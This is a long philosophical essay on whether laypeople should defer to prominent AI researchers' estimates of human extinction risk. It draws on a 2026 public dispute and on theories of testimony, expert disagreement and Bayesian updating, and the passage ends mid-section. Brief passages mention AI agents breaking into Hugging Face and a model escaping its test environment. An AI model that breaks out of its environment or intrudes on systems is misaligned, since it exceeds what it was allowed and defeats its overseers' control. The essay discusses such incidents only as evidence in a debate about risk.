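# Whether the credibility of prominent AI researchers is a sound basis for estimating the risk of human extinction

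## The argument from eminent researchers, and the terms it needs

Several of the scientists who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill everyone, and some of them estimate the chance, often at 10 or 20 per cent. Most people who hear such an estimate cannot check it, because they do not know how engineers train a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, and could not tell a good technical argument about its dangers from a bad one. Many of them instead reason that if Geoffrey Hinton, or the head of a leading AI laboratory, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, it would be rash to believe something very different. Whether that reasoning is good is a separate question from whether AI will cause extinction, since a belief can turn out true or false however well someone reasoned to it.

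### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

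Coxon's warning became harder to dismiss when people still employed at Anthropic agreed with it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply of Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that Hubinger was giving his own estimate, not his employer's, and that Coxon meant future systems that can improve themselves, not today's chatbots.

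Coxon reported what his colleagues at two companies believed, whereas Hubinger made a claim about the fate of humanity. A reader can draw a conclusion about AI from Coxon's report only by treating those beliefs as a guide to the facts, which Jensen Huang declined to do.

Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so he has a large stake in the outcome. He said in an interview that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Then, in an episode of the *New York Times* podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* published on 23 September, Klein put Hinton's estimate to him. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). He also called it irresponsible of Hinton to say such things (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship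 the product'*).

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Their opinions carry weight because today's AI relies on methods they developed, and a layperson could hardly find better people to ask what such systems can do. According to a Greek news report, iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, Hinton told the makers of a documentary that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to stake all of it on this warning.

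### What the numbers are numbers for

Readers need to know what event Hinton's or Hubinger's figure refers to before they can sensibly move towards it, and in this dispute that was often unclear. *Extinction* means the death of all humans. *Existential catastrophe* also covers any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to machines. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". That loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, but he presents mass death as a possibility and does not mention extinction.

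People in the field often skip the distinction and ask for a person's *p(doom)*, an informal name for how strongly that person believes AI will cause a catastrophe. Speakers differ on which catastrophe they mean and by when. Coxon called the word "doom" kind of silly in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Sources attach the same estimate from Hinton to different outcomes. The Axios article on the extinction debate gives 10 to 20 per cent as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Scribner gives that range for "societal collapse", which could leave millions of survivors, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives it for catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is even vaguer.

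A hearer is likely to mistake a researcher's figure for existential catastrophe for a figure for extinction, and so will usually overestimate the researcher's figure for extinction. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's figure for it can never be higher than their figure for existential catastrophe, and will usually be lower. Suppose a researcher puts existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks half of such catastrophes would kill everyone. Her figure for extinction is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, and a newspaper reader who takes the 20 per cent for an extinction figure has doubled it.

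Dates matter in the same way. Huang's zero was for 2030 and Hubinger's 10 per cent was for the next decade, so both men could be right. Huang does reject the longer forecast too. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that he called the end of humanity "complete nonsense", with no date attached. But a reader could not have known from the two forecasts alone that the men disagreed.

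### The argument in premises

Stating the argument requires four more terms. A *credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, Hubinger's credence in extinction within a decade is above 0.1. *Testimony* is a person's statement that something is true, used by a hearer as a reason to believe it. *Deference* is moving one's credence towards another person's because they hold it, whether or not one has followed their reasons. *Direct evidence* is evidence and arguments about AI systems, as opposed to evidence about what experts believe. A laboratory's record of a model breaking out of its test environment is direct evidence, but a report that the laboratory's staff are frightened is not, even if the breakout is what frightened them.

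Someone who cannot assess machine learning, and who defers to those who can, might set out the reasoning like this:

1. Expertise: These people understand machine learning far better than I do.
2. Relevance: That understanding bears on the risk of extinction.
3. Sincerity: They report their beliefs sincerely.
4. Representativeness: Those who speak are representative of those who know.
5. Conclusion: So my credence should move towards theirs.

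Hardly anyone disputes the expertise premise for Hinton. But the phrase "these people" groups together speakers whom we have different reasons to trust. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, is eminent, whereas Coxon's testimony is valuable because of what he saw inside Anthropic, though he had been there for only four months. Axios appealed to this kind of access when it reported the posts by Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, saying that it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously" because insiders see models that the public has not. The same article calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The two statements are compatible, because people who rely on testimony usually can't check it themselves and would need it much less if they could.

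Huang's remark about scientists is an attack on the relevance premise. He is right about the method, and Hinton, who calls his own figure a "gut feeling", does not claim otherwise. The figure may still be informative. A car owner should take seriously a mechanic who listens to the engine and says it probably won't last the winter, even though the mechanic has run no experiment. But the mechanic has heard many engines, some of which later failed, and AI researchers have no past extinctions to learn from in the same way. Someone who defends the relevance premise therefore has to explain how knowing a lot about neural networks improves a person's hunches about extinction. Huang also complains that the people who predict doom have a "horrible" track record, which is a reason to think that such knowledge does not improve their hunches.

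Hinton replied in a CNN interview, reported in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, so Huang should not be so confident. The objection is fair, because an estimate of zero is also a judgement, and a bolder one than 10 per cent since it leaves no room for error. But it does not show that 10 per cent is about right. If nobody can calculate the risk, Hinton cannot either, and the hearer still needs a reason to prefer his judgement to Huang's.

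Huang has also challenged the sincerity premise by questioning whether the speakers mean what they say. He attributed the warnings to "ulterior reasons", perhaps politics or a wish for attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. In July he had suggested to Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". In an interview at the start of the year, he asked what chief executives and people with doctorates intend when they bring governments stories about the end of the world. But when the interviewer asked whether they were trying to stifle smaller competitors, he said he did not know, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the AI 'doomer narrative'*.

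This objection is hard to apply to Coxon. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would vest, and so had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. But a person can give up a fortune for a belief and be mistaken about it, so proof that Coxon is sincere would remove one reason for ignoring him without supporting the relevance premise.

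The remaining premise is that the researchers cited are representative of expert opinion. Huang challenged it when he urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. Critics can also name well-qualified people who are not alarmed, or not in the same way. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* lists LeCun, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell, all prominent researchers or critics of AI, as doubting that present-day neural networks show uncontrollable superintelligence to be imminent. LeCun is a particular problem for the argument because he shared the Turing Award with Hinton, so anyone who moves towards Hinton's view because of the award has the same reason to move towards LeCun's.

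Defenders of the argument can answer that many people in the field are worried. Klein raised with Huang a letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories, about the competitive pressure on their companies not to slow down alone. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. These numbers show that the concern extends well beyond a few famous men, but they are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because a list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the letter and decided not to sign. A person can also sign a call for action without having any particular estimate of the probability of extinction.

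Someone could also accept all four premises and resist the conclusion. They might say that experts base their beliefs on direct evidence, so the sensible thing to do is examine that evidence. This is good advice for someone with the time and training, but the argument from eminent researchers matters most to people who have neither.

### How much the argument is meant to prove

"Move towards" is very vague, and people who argue about whether to trust Hinton are often defending or attacking conclusions of quite different strength. For example, a hearer might think the probability of extinction from AI is 1 per cent, then learn that a researcher she respects puts it at 10 per cent.

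She might conclude only that the risk deserves a hearing. Her credence can stay at 1 per cent while she reads more or asks her government to investigate. In May 2023, Hinton, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and hundreds of others signed a short public statement calling for little more than this. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they gave no probability. Hinton has since said, in an interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious. This modest conclusion hardly needs the representativeness premise. In a hypothetical example from Axios, Boeing's head of safety tells a passenger that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in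 catastrophe. The passenger would want an investigation even if every other engineer at Boeing disagreed, and she could want one without believing the figure.

A stronger conclusion is that her credence should rise, perhaps to 2 or 5 per cent. For this to follow, the researcher must be not only worth listening to but also more likely to say "10 per cent" if the danger is great than if it is small. If he would have said it either way, she has learned nothing from it. The size of the rise depends on all four premises. Some people would instead have to lower their credence. A man who read Coxon's post in a panic and came away thinking extinction more likely than not would have to lower his a long way to get closer to 10 per cent.

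The strongest conclusion is that her credence should equal the researcher's. This follows only if she has no direct evidence and knows of no other expert whose view deserves any weight. She must also know what the researcher's credence is and how firmly he holds it. Inside a laboratory, as the same Axios article observes, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", and an outsider who repeats it as a precise estimate will hold it more firmly than the person she got it from. She could not copy Hubinger's credence at all, because he said "more than 10 per cent", which fits 11 per cent as well as it fits 60.

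## When one expert's word is evidence

Someone who cannot adopt Hinton's estimate of the risk may still have reason to move their own estimate towards it. Logic textbooks long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Philosophers now generally accept that this was too strict, but they disagree about how much weight an expert's word deserves and how a non-expert should use it.

### Why it can be rational to trust experts

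In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed beliefs he held without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence makes sense only to people with years of training.

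Hardwig argued that a person in this position can still believe rationally if she has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. To adapt one of his examples, a cancer researcher tells a patient that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. The patient has not read the studies and could not judge them if she did. But she can find out that the researcher has spent years on the question, which gives her grounds to think he has the evidence she lacks. If that did not make her belief rational, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society discovered more.

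Experts rely on other people's knowledge outside their own specialty, just as everyone else does. Hardwig described a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many could not have said where a given number in the article came from. An AI researcher who warns that a machine might design a lethal virus is likewise relying on what biologists have told him.

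Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational for a layperson to think for herself, because only someone with the expert's training can tell whether her objections are any good. But he was writing about questions on which there is evidence, and he thought experts more reliable than other people where long inquiry is an effective way of finding the answer. He also held that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Researchers can find out whether laetrile works through medical studies, but nobody can run a comparable study of human extinction. A layperson therefore has good reason to believe that Hinton has thought hard about the question, but much less reason to believe that he has evidence that would settle it. Hardwig added that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. Because LeCun disagrees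 with Hinton, Hardwig's argument does not justify simply adopting Hinton's estimate of 10 or 20 per cent.

Hardwig denied that the patient has *evidence* that laetrile is useless, because her hearing of the case against laetrile does not strengthen it. This is partly a dispute about the word "evidence". The researcher's statement makes it more probable to her that laetrile is useless, and most people would call that evidence. But Hardwig was right that passing a belief along adds nothing to the case for it. If a million newspaper readers come to fear extinction because Hinton does, the case for fearing it is no stronger than it was when only he feared it.

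### Questions to put to an appeal to authority

Some appeals to authority are still bad, and a hearer needs a way to identify them. Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, treated such appeals as *defeasible*, meaning that they stand until someone gives a good enough reason against them. His *Media Argumentation* lists six questions that can reveal such reasons.

Douglas Walton proposed six questions for judging an appeal to expert opinion. The first is how credible the speaker is as an expert, and few people are more credible on neural networks than Geoffrey Hinton. The second is whether the speaker is an expert in the field the claim belongs to. That is much less clear, because it is hard to say what field human extinction belongs to. The third is what the expert said that implies the claim, and news reports differ on which outcome Hinton's figure is for. The fourth is whether the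 expert is personally reliable, and a layperson has no particular reason to doubt Hinton's honesty. The fifth is whether other experts agree, and Yann LeCun does not. The last is whether there is evidence behind the assertion. Hinton gives arguments for being worried, but they do not yield a number.

An unsatisfactory answer to one of these questions does not show the claim to be false. Walton's later paper *On a razor's edge* (2014) uses an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it removes that reason, but the object may still be red. Huang's remark that a claim does not become scientific by coming from a scientist has the same effect. If he is right, the hearer loses a reason to believe the risk is 10 per cent but gains no reason to believe it is zero.

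Moti Mizrahi thinks arguments from expert opinion are weak in general. Botting (2018) restates his reasoning in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*: an expert's word is a weak reason for a claim unless it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and research on expert judgements made under uncertainty indicates that it does not. According to Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, experts making such judgements are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance, and they are prone to much the same biases. Walton replied that Mizrahi had reduced the argument to "the expert says it, therefore it is true" and refused to consider any further premises.

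Mizrahi's standard for a good appeal to authority seems right, but his claim that experts fail it is too sweeping. If an astronomer says there will be an eclipse on a certain day, there very probably will be. But a forecast of human extinction is much more like the uncertain judgements in his research than like an eclipse prediction. Unless AI researchers are shown to have some skill at forecasting, his doubts apply more strongly to Hinton's estimate than to most of what an astronomer or a doctor says.

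### What a novice can check

Hardwig had called the layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, thought that a novice could see a little. He imagined someone who has to choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert herself, and he named five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
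- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to make them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

A layperson choosing between Hinton and LeCun will find that these differ a lot in how much they help.

A novice can make only limited use of the experts' arguments, because much of what experts say in support of a view is *esoteric*, Goldman's term for statements whose truth a novice cannot judge. She can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other does not, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warned that speed and smoothness are a poor guide, since people can practise them. The warning matters here because the public mostly sees this dispute in interviews, where the two sides seldom appear together or answer each other point by point.

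Agreement from other experts helps only to the extent that they formed their opinions independently, which is hard for an outsider to find out. Credentials are much easier to check, but the people who award them certify that someone has mastered a field's methods and accepted facts. The judges of the Turing Award were not assessing anybody's views on extinction, and no institution certifies people as judges of that risk. Goldman also suggested that when novices have good evidence of someone's expertise, they can infer that the people he trained have it too. LeCun, who rejects Hinton's warning, was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group, so by this reasoning he gained some of Hinton's expertise.

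An expert's financial interests are among the easiest things for a novice to discover. Goldman cited a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that finding without knowing any oncology. Anyone can also learn that Huang sells chips to AI companies and that Hinton has left Google. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see. Goldman's example is researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders because it helps with funding. AI researchers could have a similar motive for making their systems sound powerful, and a layperson comparing them with one another would not notice it.

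Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. In 2001 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning how they do it. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't refute a forecast of 10 per cent. A layperson can only look at what Hinton has predicted about other matters, such as how fast AI systems would improve, and hope that skill at those predictions carries over.

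### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

After making these checks, a hearer may decide that an expert is more reliable than she is but still have reasons of her own, for instance that people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's view should replace such reasons, so that the hearer stops weighing them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025), which is mainly about when people should defer to machines, sets out the argument for this view. If an authority is reliably right more often than the hearer, any compromise between their judgements risks making her less accurate than if she simply deferred.

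Jennifer Lackey and others reply that hearers should give an authority's word great weight but consider it alongside their other reasons. Lackey worries about people in irrational communities who have learned to trust a bad authority. A sect member who sets aside all her own reasons has no way to notice that the leader is mistaken. An expert may also have missed something the hearer knows.

The argument for replacing your own judgment with an expert's works well enough when you must answer yes or no, but less well when you can give a probability. Suppose a doctor picks the right one of two equally likely diagnoses 90 per cent of the time, her patient guesses correctly from his symptoms 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the doctor is right in 86 per cent of cases, so a patient who sometimes overrules her will do worse than one who never does. If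 the patient ignores his own guess, he will be 90 per cent confident in the doctor's diagnosis every time. If he takes his guess into account, he will be 86 per cent confident when they disagree and 93 per cent confident when they agree, and both figures will prove accurate in the long run.

P(doom) is a credence, so the case for adding an expert's estimate to one's own evidence is stronger than the case for replacing one's own judgment with it. But the two views lead to similar conclusions about Hinton's estimate. The argument for replacement applies only to an authority who reliably outperforms the hearer, and nobody has shown that anyone is reliably better than others at forecasting extinction. Lange himself proposes that people withhold or reconsider their deference when a question lies outside the domain in which an authority has proved itself, or when a comparably reliable authority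 disagrees. He wrote these conditions for AI systems, but Hinton's estimate meets both.

### How far a warning should move a hearer

Someone who adds an expert's word to her other reasons needs to know how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, answers this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest when it uses odds:

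odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Let H be the hypothesis that advanced AI poses a serious danger that nobody has solved. A hearer thinks that the chance of extinction is 30 per cent if H is true and 0.1 per cent if H is false. Her credence in H is 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her credence in extinction is then

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0309, or 3.1 per cent.

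Now an eminent researcher issues a warning. She judges that someone like him would have a 60 per cent chance of doing so if H were true and a 20 per cent chance if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds on H go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25 per cent, and her credence in extinction becomes

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.07575, or 7.6 per cent.

She might instead think he is a gloomy man who would probably have warned people anyway, with a 60 per cent chance of doing so if H is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so her credence in H rises only to about 12 per cent and her credence in extinction to 3.6 per cent.

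The numbers are invented, and nobody can look up the likelihood ratio for Geoffrey Hinton. But the example shows that the dispute over his credibility is about how large that ratio is. An insincere speaker would be about as likely to warn if H were false as if it were true. The same is true of a sincere speaker whose training had taught him nothing about the danger. In both cases the ratio would be close to 1, however famous the speaker was.

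The hearer has also moved without using the researcher's number. She ends at 7.6 per cent because his warning is evidence for H, not because she compromised between her figure and his. The warning would need a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 to move her to 10 per cent, and about 18 to move her to 20 per cent. It could never take her above 30 per cent, because that is the chance she gives extinction if she is certain of H.

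The size of his estimate does matter if the hearer is already more frightened than he is. If her credence in H were 50 per cent, her credence in extinction would start at 15 per cent, and a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to over 22 per cent. It would be strange to reach that figure because a respected man had said "10 per cent". Her mistake would be to treat his statement simply as a warning, when she has heard that someone who knows the field is less worried than she is. He would be more likely to say "10 per cent" if the danger were modest, so the likelihood ratio has to be for that particular statement.

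Bayes' rule also requires the hearer to take good news as seriously as bad. If a researcher has a 60 per cent chance of warning when H is true and a 20 per cent chance when it is false, his chances of not warning are 40 and 80 per cent, so his silence has a likelihood ratio of one half. If he had looked into the matter and kept quiet, her credence in extinction should have fallen from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent. Someone who raises her credence when Hinton sounds the alarm, but would not have lowered it if he had said that all was well, is not treating his word as evidence.

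### When the argument makes the reputation redundant

The hearer often learns the researcher's reasons as well as his conclusion, and then has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and was among the first to warn of extinction from AI, explained the problem with a lawn sprinkler in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it is running there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. A person who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 per cent. A person who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is night should not change her estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler *screens off* the night.

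Yudkowsky thought that expert belief works similarly. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument).

So a person who knows the whole argument and can judge it learns almost nothing more from the reputation of whoever made it. He allowed that reputation still counts for a little, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and because some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire.

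Ignoring this can lead to a large error. Suppose the hearer who started at 3.1 per cent understands Hinton's argument thoroughly and gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. If she then applies another factor of 3 because the argument comes from a Nobel laureate, her odds on H become even and her credence in extinction rises to 15 per cent, about double what it should be.

Most people who rely on Hinton are in no danger of this mistake, because they cannot judge his argument. Yudkowsky said that technical arguments are just impressive noises to a listener without enough technical knowledge. An argument that sounds clear is a harder case. On LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years, one participant summarised a reason Hinton gives for thinking digital minds superior to ours. Many identical copies of a program can learn from different data at the same time, then pool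 what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that store it. A layperson can follow all of that, but she cannot tell how large the advantage is or what a well-informed opponent would say about it. She therefore still depends on Hinton's reputation, and may not realise it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out in 2024 that popular cranks benefit from this, because their audiences wrongly think they know enough to follow a technical argument.

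Even a listener with the right training may not have heard all of an expert's reasons. Another commenter observed that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. If Hinton's belief rests partly on a feel for these systems that he cannot put into words, it is additional evidence even for a specialist who knows his published arguments.

People who have studied the arguments seem to care less about Hinton's authority. The LessWrong discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* began with someone who had changed his mind very little because of either Hinton or LeCun, and who thought activists cared more about Hinton than researchers did. We would expect that difference if the researchers already knew the arguments and Hinton's opinion mostly added nothing to them. A commenter replied that Hinton's concern is evidence that worrying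 about AI isn't silly, rather than evidence that the worry is correct. For many laypeople the two are hard to separate. Someone who gave H a low credence because the idea sounded silly loses that reason when she learns it isn't, and should raise her credence.

### Whether skill with neural networks carries over

So far the hearer has assumed that Hinton's work gives him some insight into the danger. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when people competent in one field pass judgement in another where they are not. Linus Pauling, a much-cited case, won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medicine, on evidence that did not persuade most doctors. Ballantyne also points out that some questions require the skills of several fields, so a specialist in one can trespass without noticing.

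The risk of human extinction from AI depends on questions from several fields. These include whether engineers can build systems more capable than people, and whether such systems would pursue aims their makers did not intend. The risk also depends on whether companies and governments would notice the danger in time and stop, and whether a hostile system could kill every human being, including those on remote islands. Hinton has expertise in what neural networks may become able to do, and his views on their aims deserve some weight. But he has no special training in how governments behave or in what it would take to kill eight billion people.

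The LessWrong post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* examines how far the authority of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun extends to AI risk. Its author wondered whether a friend, who was unconvinced by the case for AI risk until he heard Hinton, should have been swayed. In the pioneers' favour, each had worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years. They began when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and persisted through a barren period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. They turned out to be right about which approach would work when most of their colleagues were wrong.

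The author gives three reasons for caution. When the post appeared, the three men had published only one major paper between them in the previous five years, so they knew less about the newest systems than the people building them. They had backed neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which the author thinks is probably not why the networks succeeded. Like almost everyone else, they had also failed to predict how fast AI would advance in the preceding few years. The author concludes that there are "no real experts in this domain", at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. The author would give the pioneers' views more weight than most people's, but less than those of equally eminent people on most other questions, and thinks the friend had moved too far.

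That conclusion seems about right, but the complaint about the brain is weak. As a reader objected in a comment on the post, the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because it is so capable, and they did end up with very capable networks. In reply, the author mentioned that Hinton became worried about superintelligence while working on a learning method closer to the brain's, when he realised that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was going to be better than anything inspired by the brain. That detail helps Hinton, because this was a technical judgement in the middle of his own field. It gave him a reason to expect machines to overtake people, but not to expect that they would kill anyone.

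Many scientists spend their careers on unpopular methods, and the public remembers the ones whose methods won. The pioneers' single success, even an enormous one, is therefore weak evidence that they have good foresight in general. LeCun shares both this record and the Turing Award with Hinton, so neither can favour Hinton's forecast over LeCun's.

A layperson could reasonably give Hinton's word a good deal of weight on whether machines will become more capable than people, and some weight on whether anyone knows how to control them. Both questions bear on H in the worked example. But the hearer also assumed a 30 per cent chance of extinction if H is true. Hinton's warning gives her little reason to change that figure, because it depends largely on matters that an epidemiologist or a historian of war may understand better than he does.

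## When eminent experts disagree or rely on one another

Of the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, Bengio shares his alarm and LeCun rejects it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". LeCun has no such worry, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

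In an essay for UnHerd, the journalist Tom Chivers compares this disagreement with an old dispute in physics. The radiochemist Frederick Soddy argued as early as 1909 that splitting the atom could release enough energy to power cities or destroy them. In 1933 his former collaborator Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from this source was "talking moonshine". Educated people of the time could not check either man's physics, but they could find an eminent expert to support whatever they already believed. Readers today can do the same with Hinton and LeCun, and they will feel that they are deferring to an expert when they are only following their own earlier opinion.

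Chivers thinks people in 1933 should have been seriously uncertain, and that anyone seriously uncertain whether a technology could destroy the world should be a bit scared. Soddy turned out to be right, but that is partly why people still tell the story. He also didn't know how it would happen, because Leo Szilard didn't think of the nuclear chain reaction until the day after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford was correct that his own experiments used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better method.

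The advice to be uncertain is also vague, because both someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent are uncertain.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have tried to be more exact about a simpler case, in which two people disagree and each has reason to think the other is an equally good judge. They call such people *epistemic peers*. Thomas Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equal in general virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

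Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, discuss an example from David Christensen. Five friends at a restaurant agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the bill evenly. One works out in her head that each owes $43. Another, who is just as good at mental arithmetic, gets $45. Apart from the disagreement itself, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure of their answers.

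Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view*, a general rule that in such cases you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He argues that denying it leads to absurdity. If the woman could keep favouring her own answer whenever she and her friend disagreed, then after enough dinners she could conclude that she was better at arithmetic, even if nobody had ever checked a bill.

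Kelly rejects the equal weight view in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010). The rule looks right in simple cases, and he reports that many people find it obvious that two spectators who saw different horses win a race should both suspend judgement. But suppose two people study evidence that supports a credence of 20 per cent, and through carelessness one arrives at 70 and the other at 90. Under the equal weight view, they should settle on 80, but that isn't a reasonable belief when both have misread the evidence. Kelly instead proposes the *Total Evidence View*, in which the original evidence continues to count, along with the fact that a peer disagrees. Someone who judged the evidence correctly can then give her own opinion extra weight. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still thinks that something close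 to equal weight has to be correct.

This dispute matters more to Hinton and LeCun than to a layperson. If Kelly is right, one of the two may be entitled to keep his view, so LeCun's refusal to change his mind is not in itself a sign of dogmatism. But a layperson cannot tell which of them has judged the evidence correctly, and if she could, she would have little need for either. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, discussing the equal weight view, observes that a third person looking at two peers would see no reason to prefer one to the other. The two theories therefore have much the same implications for her.

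Elga has a different rule for a guru, his term for an adviser whose judgement you trust completely. The rule is to believe what the guru would believe if she also had your evidence. This is closer to how many laypeople treat Hinton, but it doesn't help someone with two gurus who contradict each other.

The three laureates may not be peers on this question, because Kelly's definition requires them to be equally familiar with the arguments about extinction, and sharing an award does not make them so. But they comment on much the same news. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun blamed people for failing to isolate the systems properly and said the agents had done what their makers designed them to do. A Chinese news report, 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"),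 says that Bengio draws a more worrying lesson from recent incidents, which he thinks show that AI systems can already plan over days or weeks. The two men seem to have much the same information.

### Averaging the three figures

The equal weight view seems to call for averaging the experts' estimates, which can be done in more than one way, and Jehle and Fitelson warn that the view is hard to state precisely in terms of probabilities. The laureates' own figures show how much the result can depend on which average is used.

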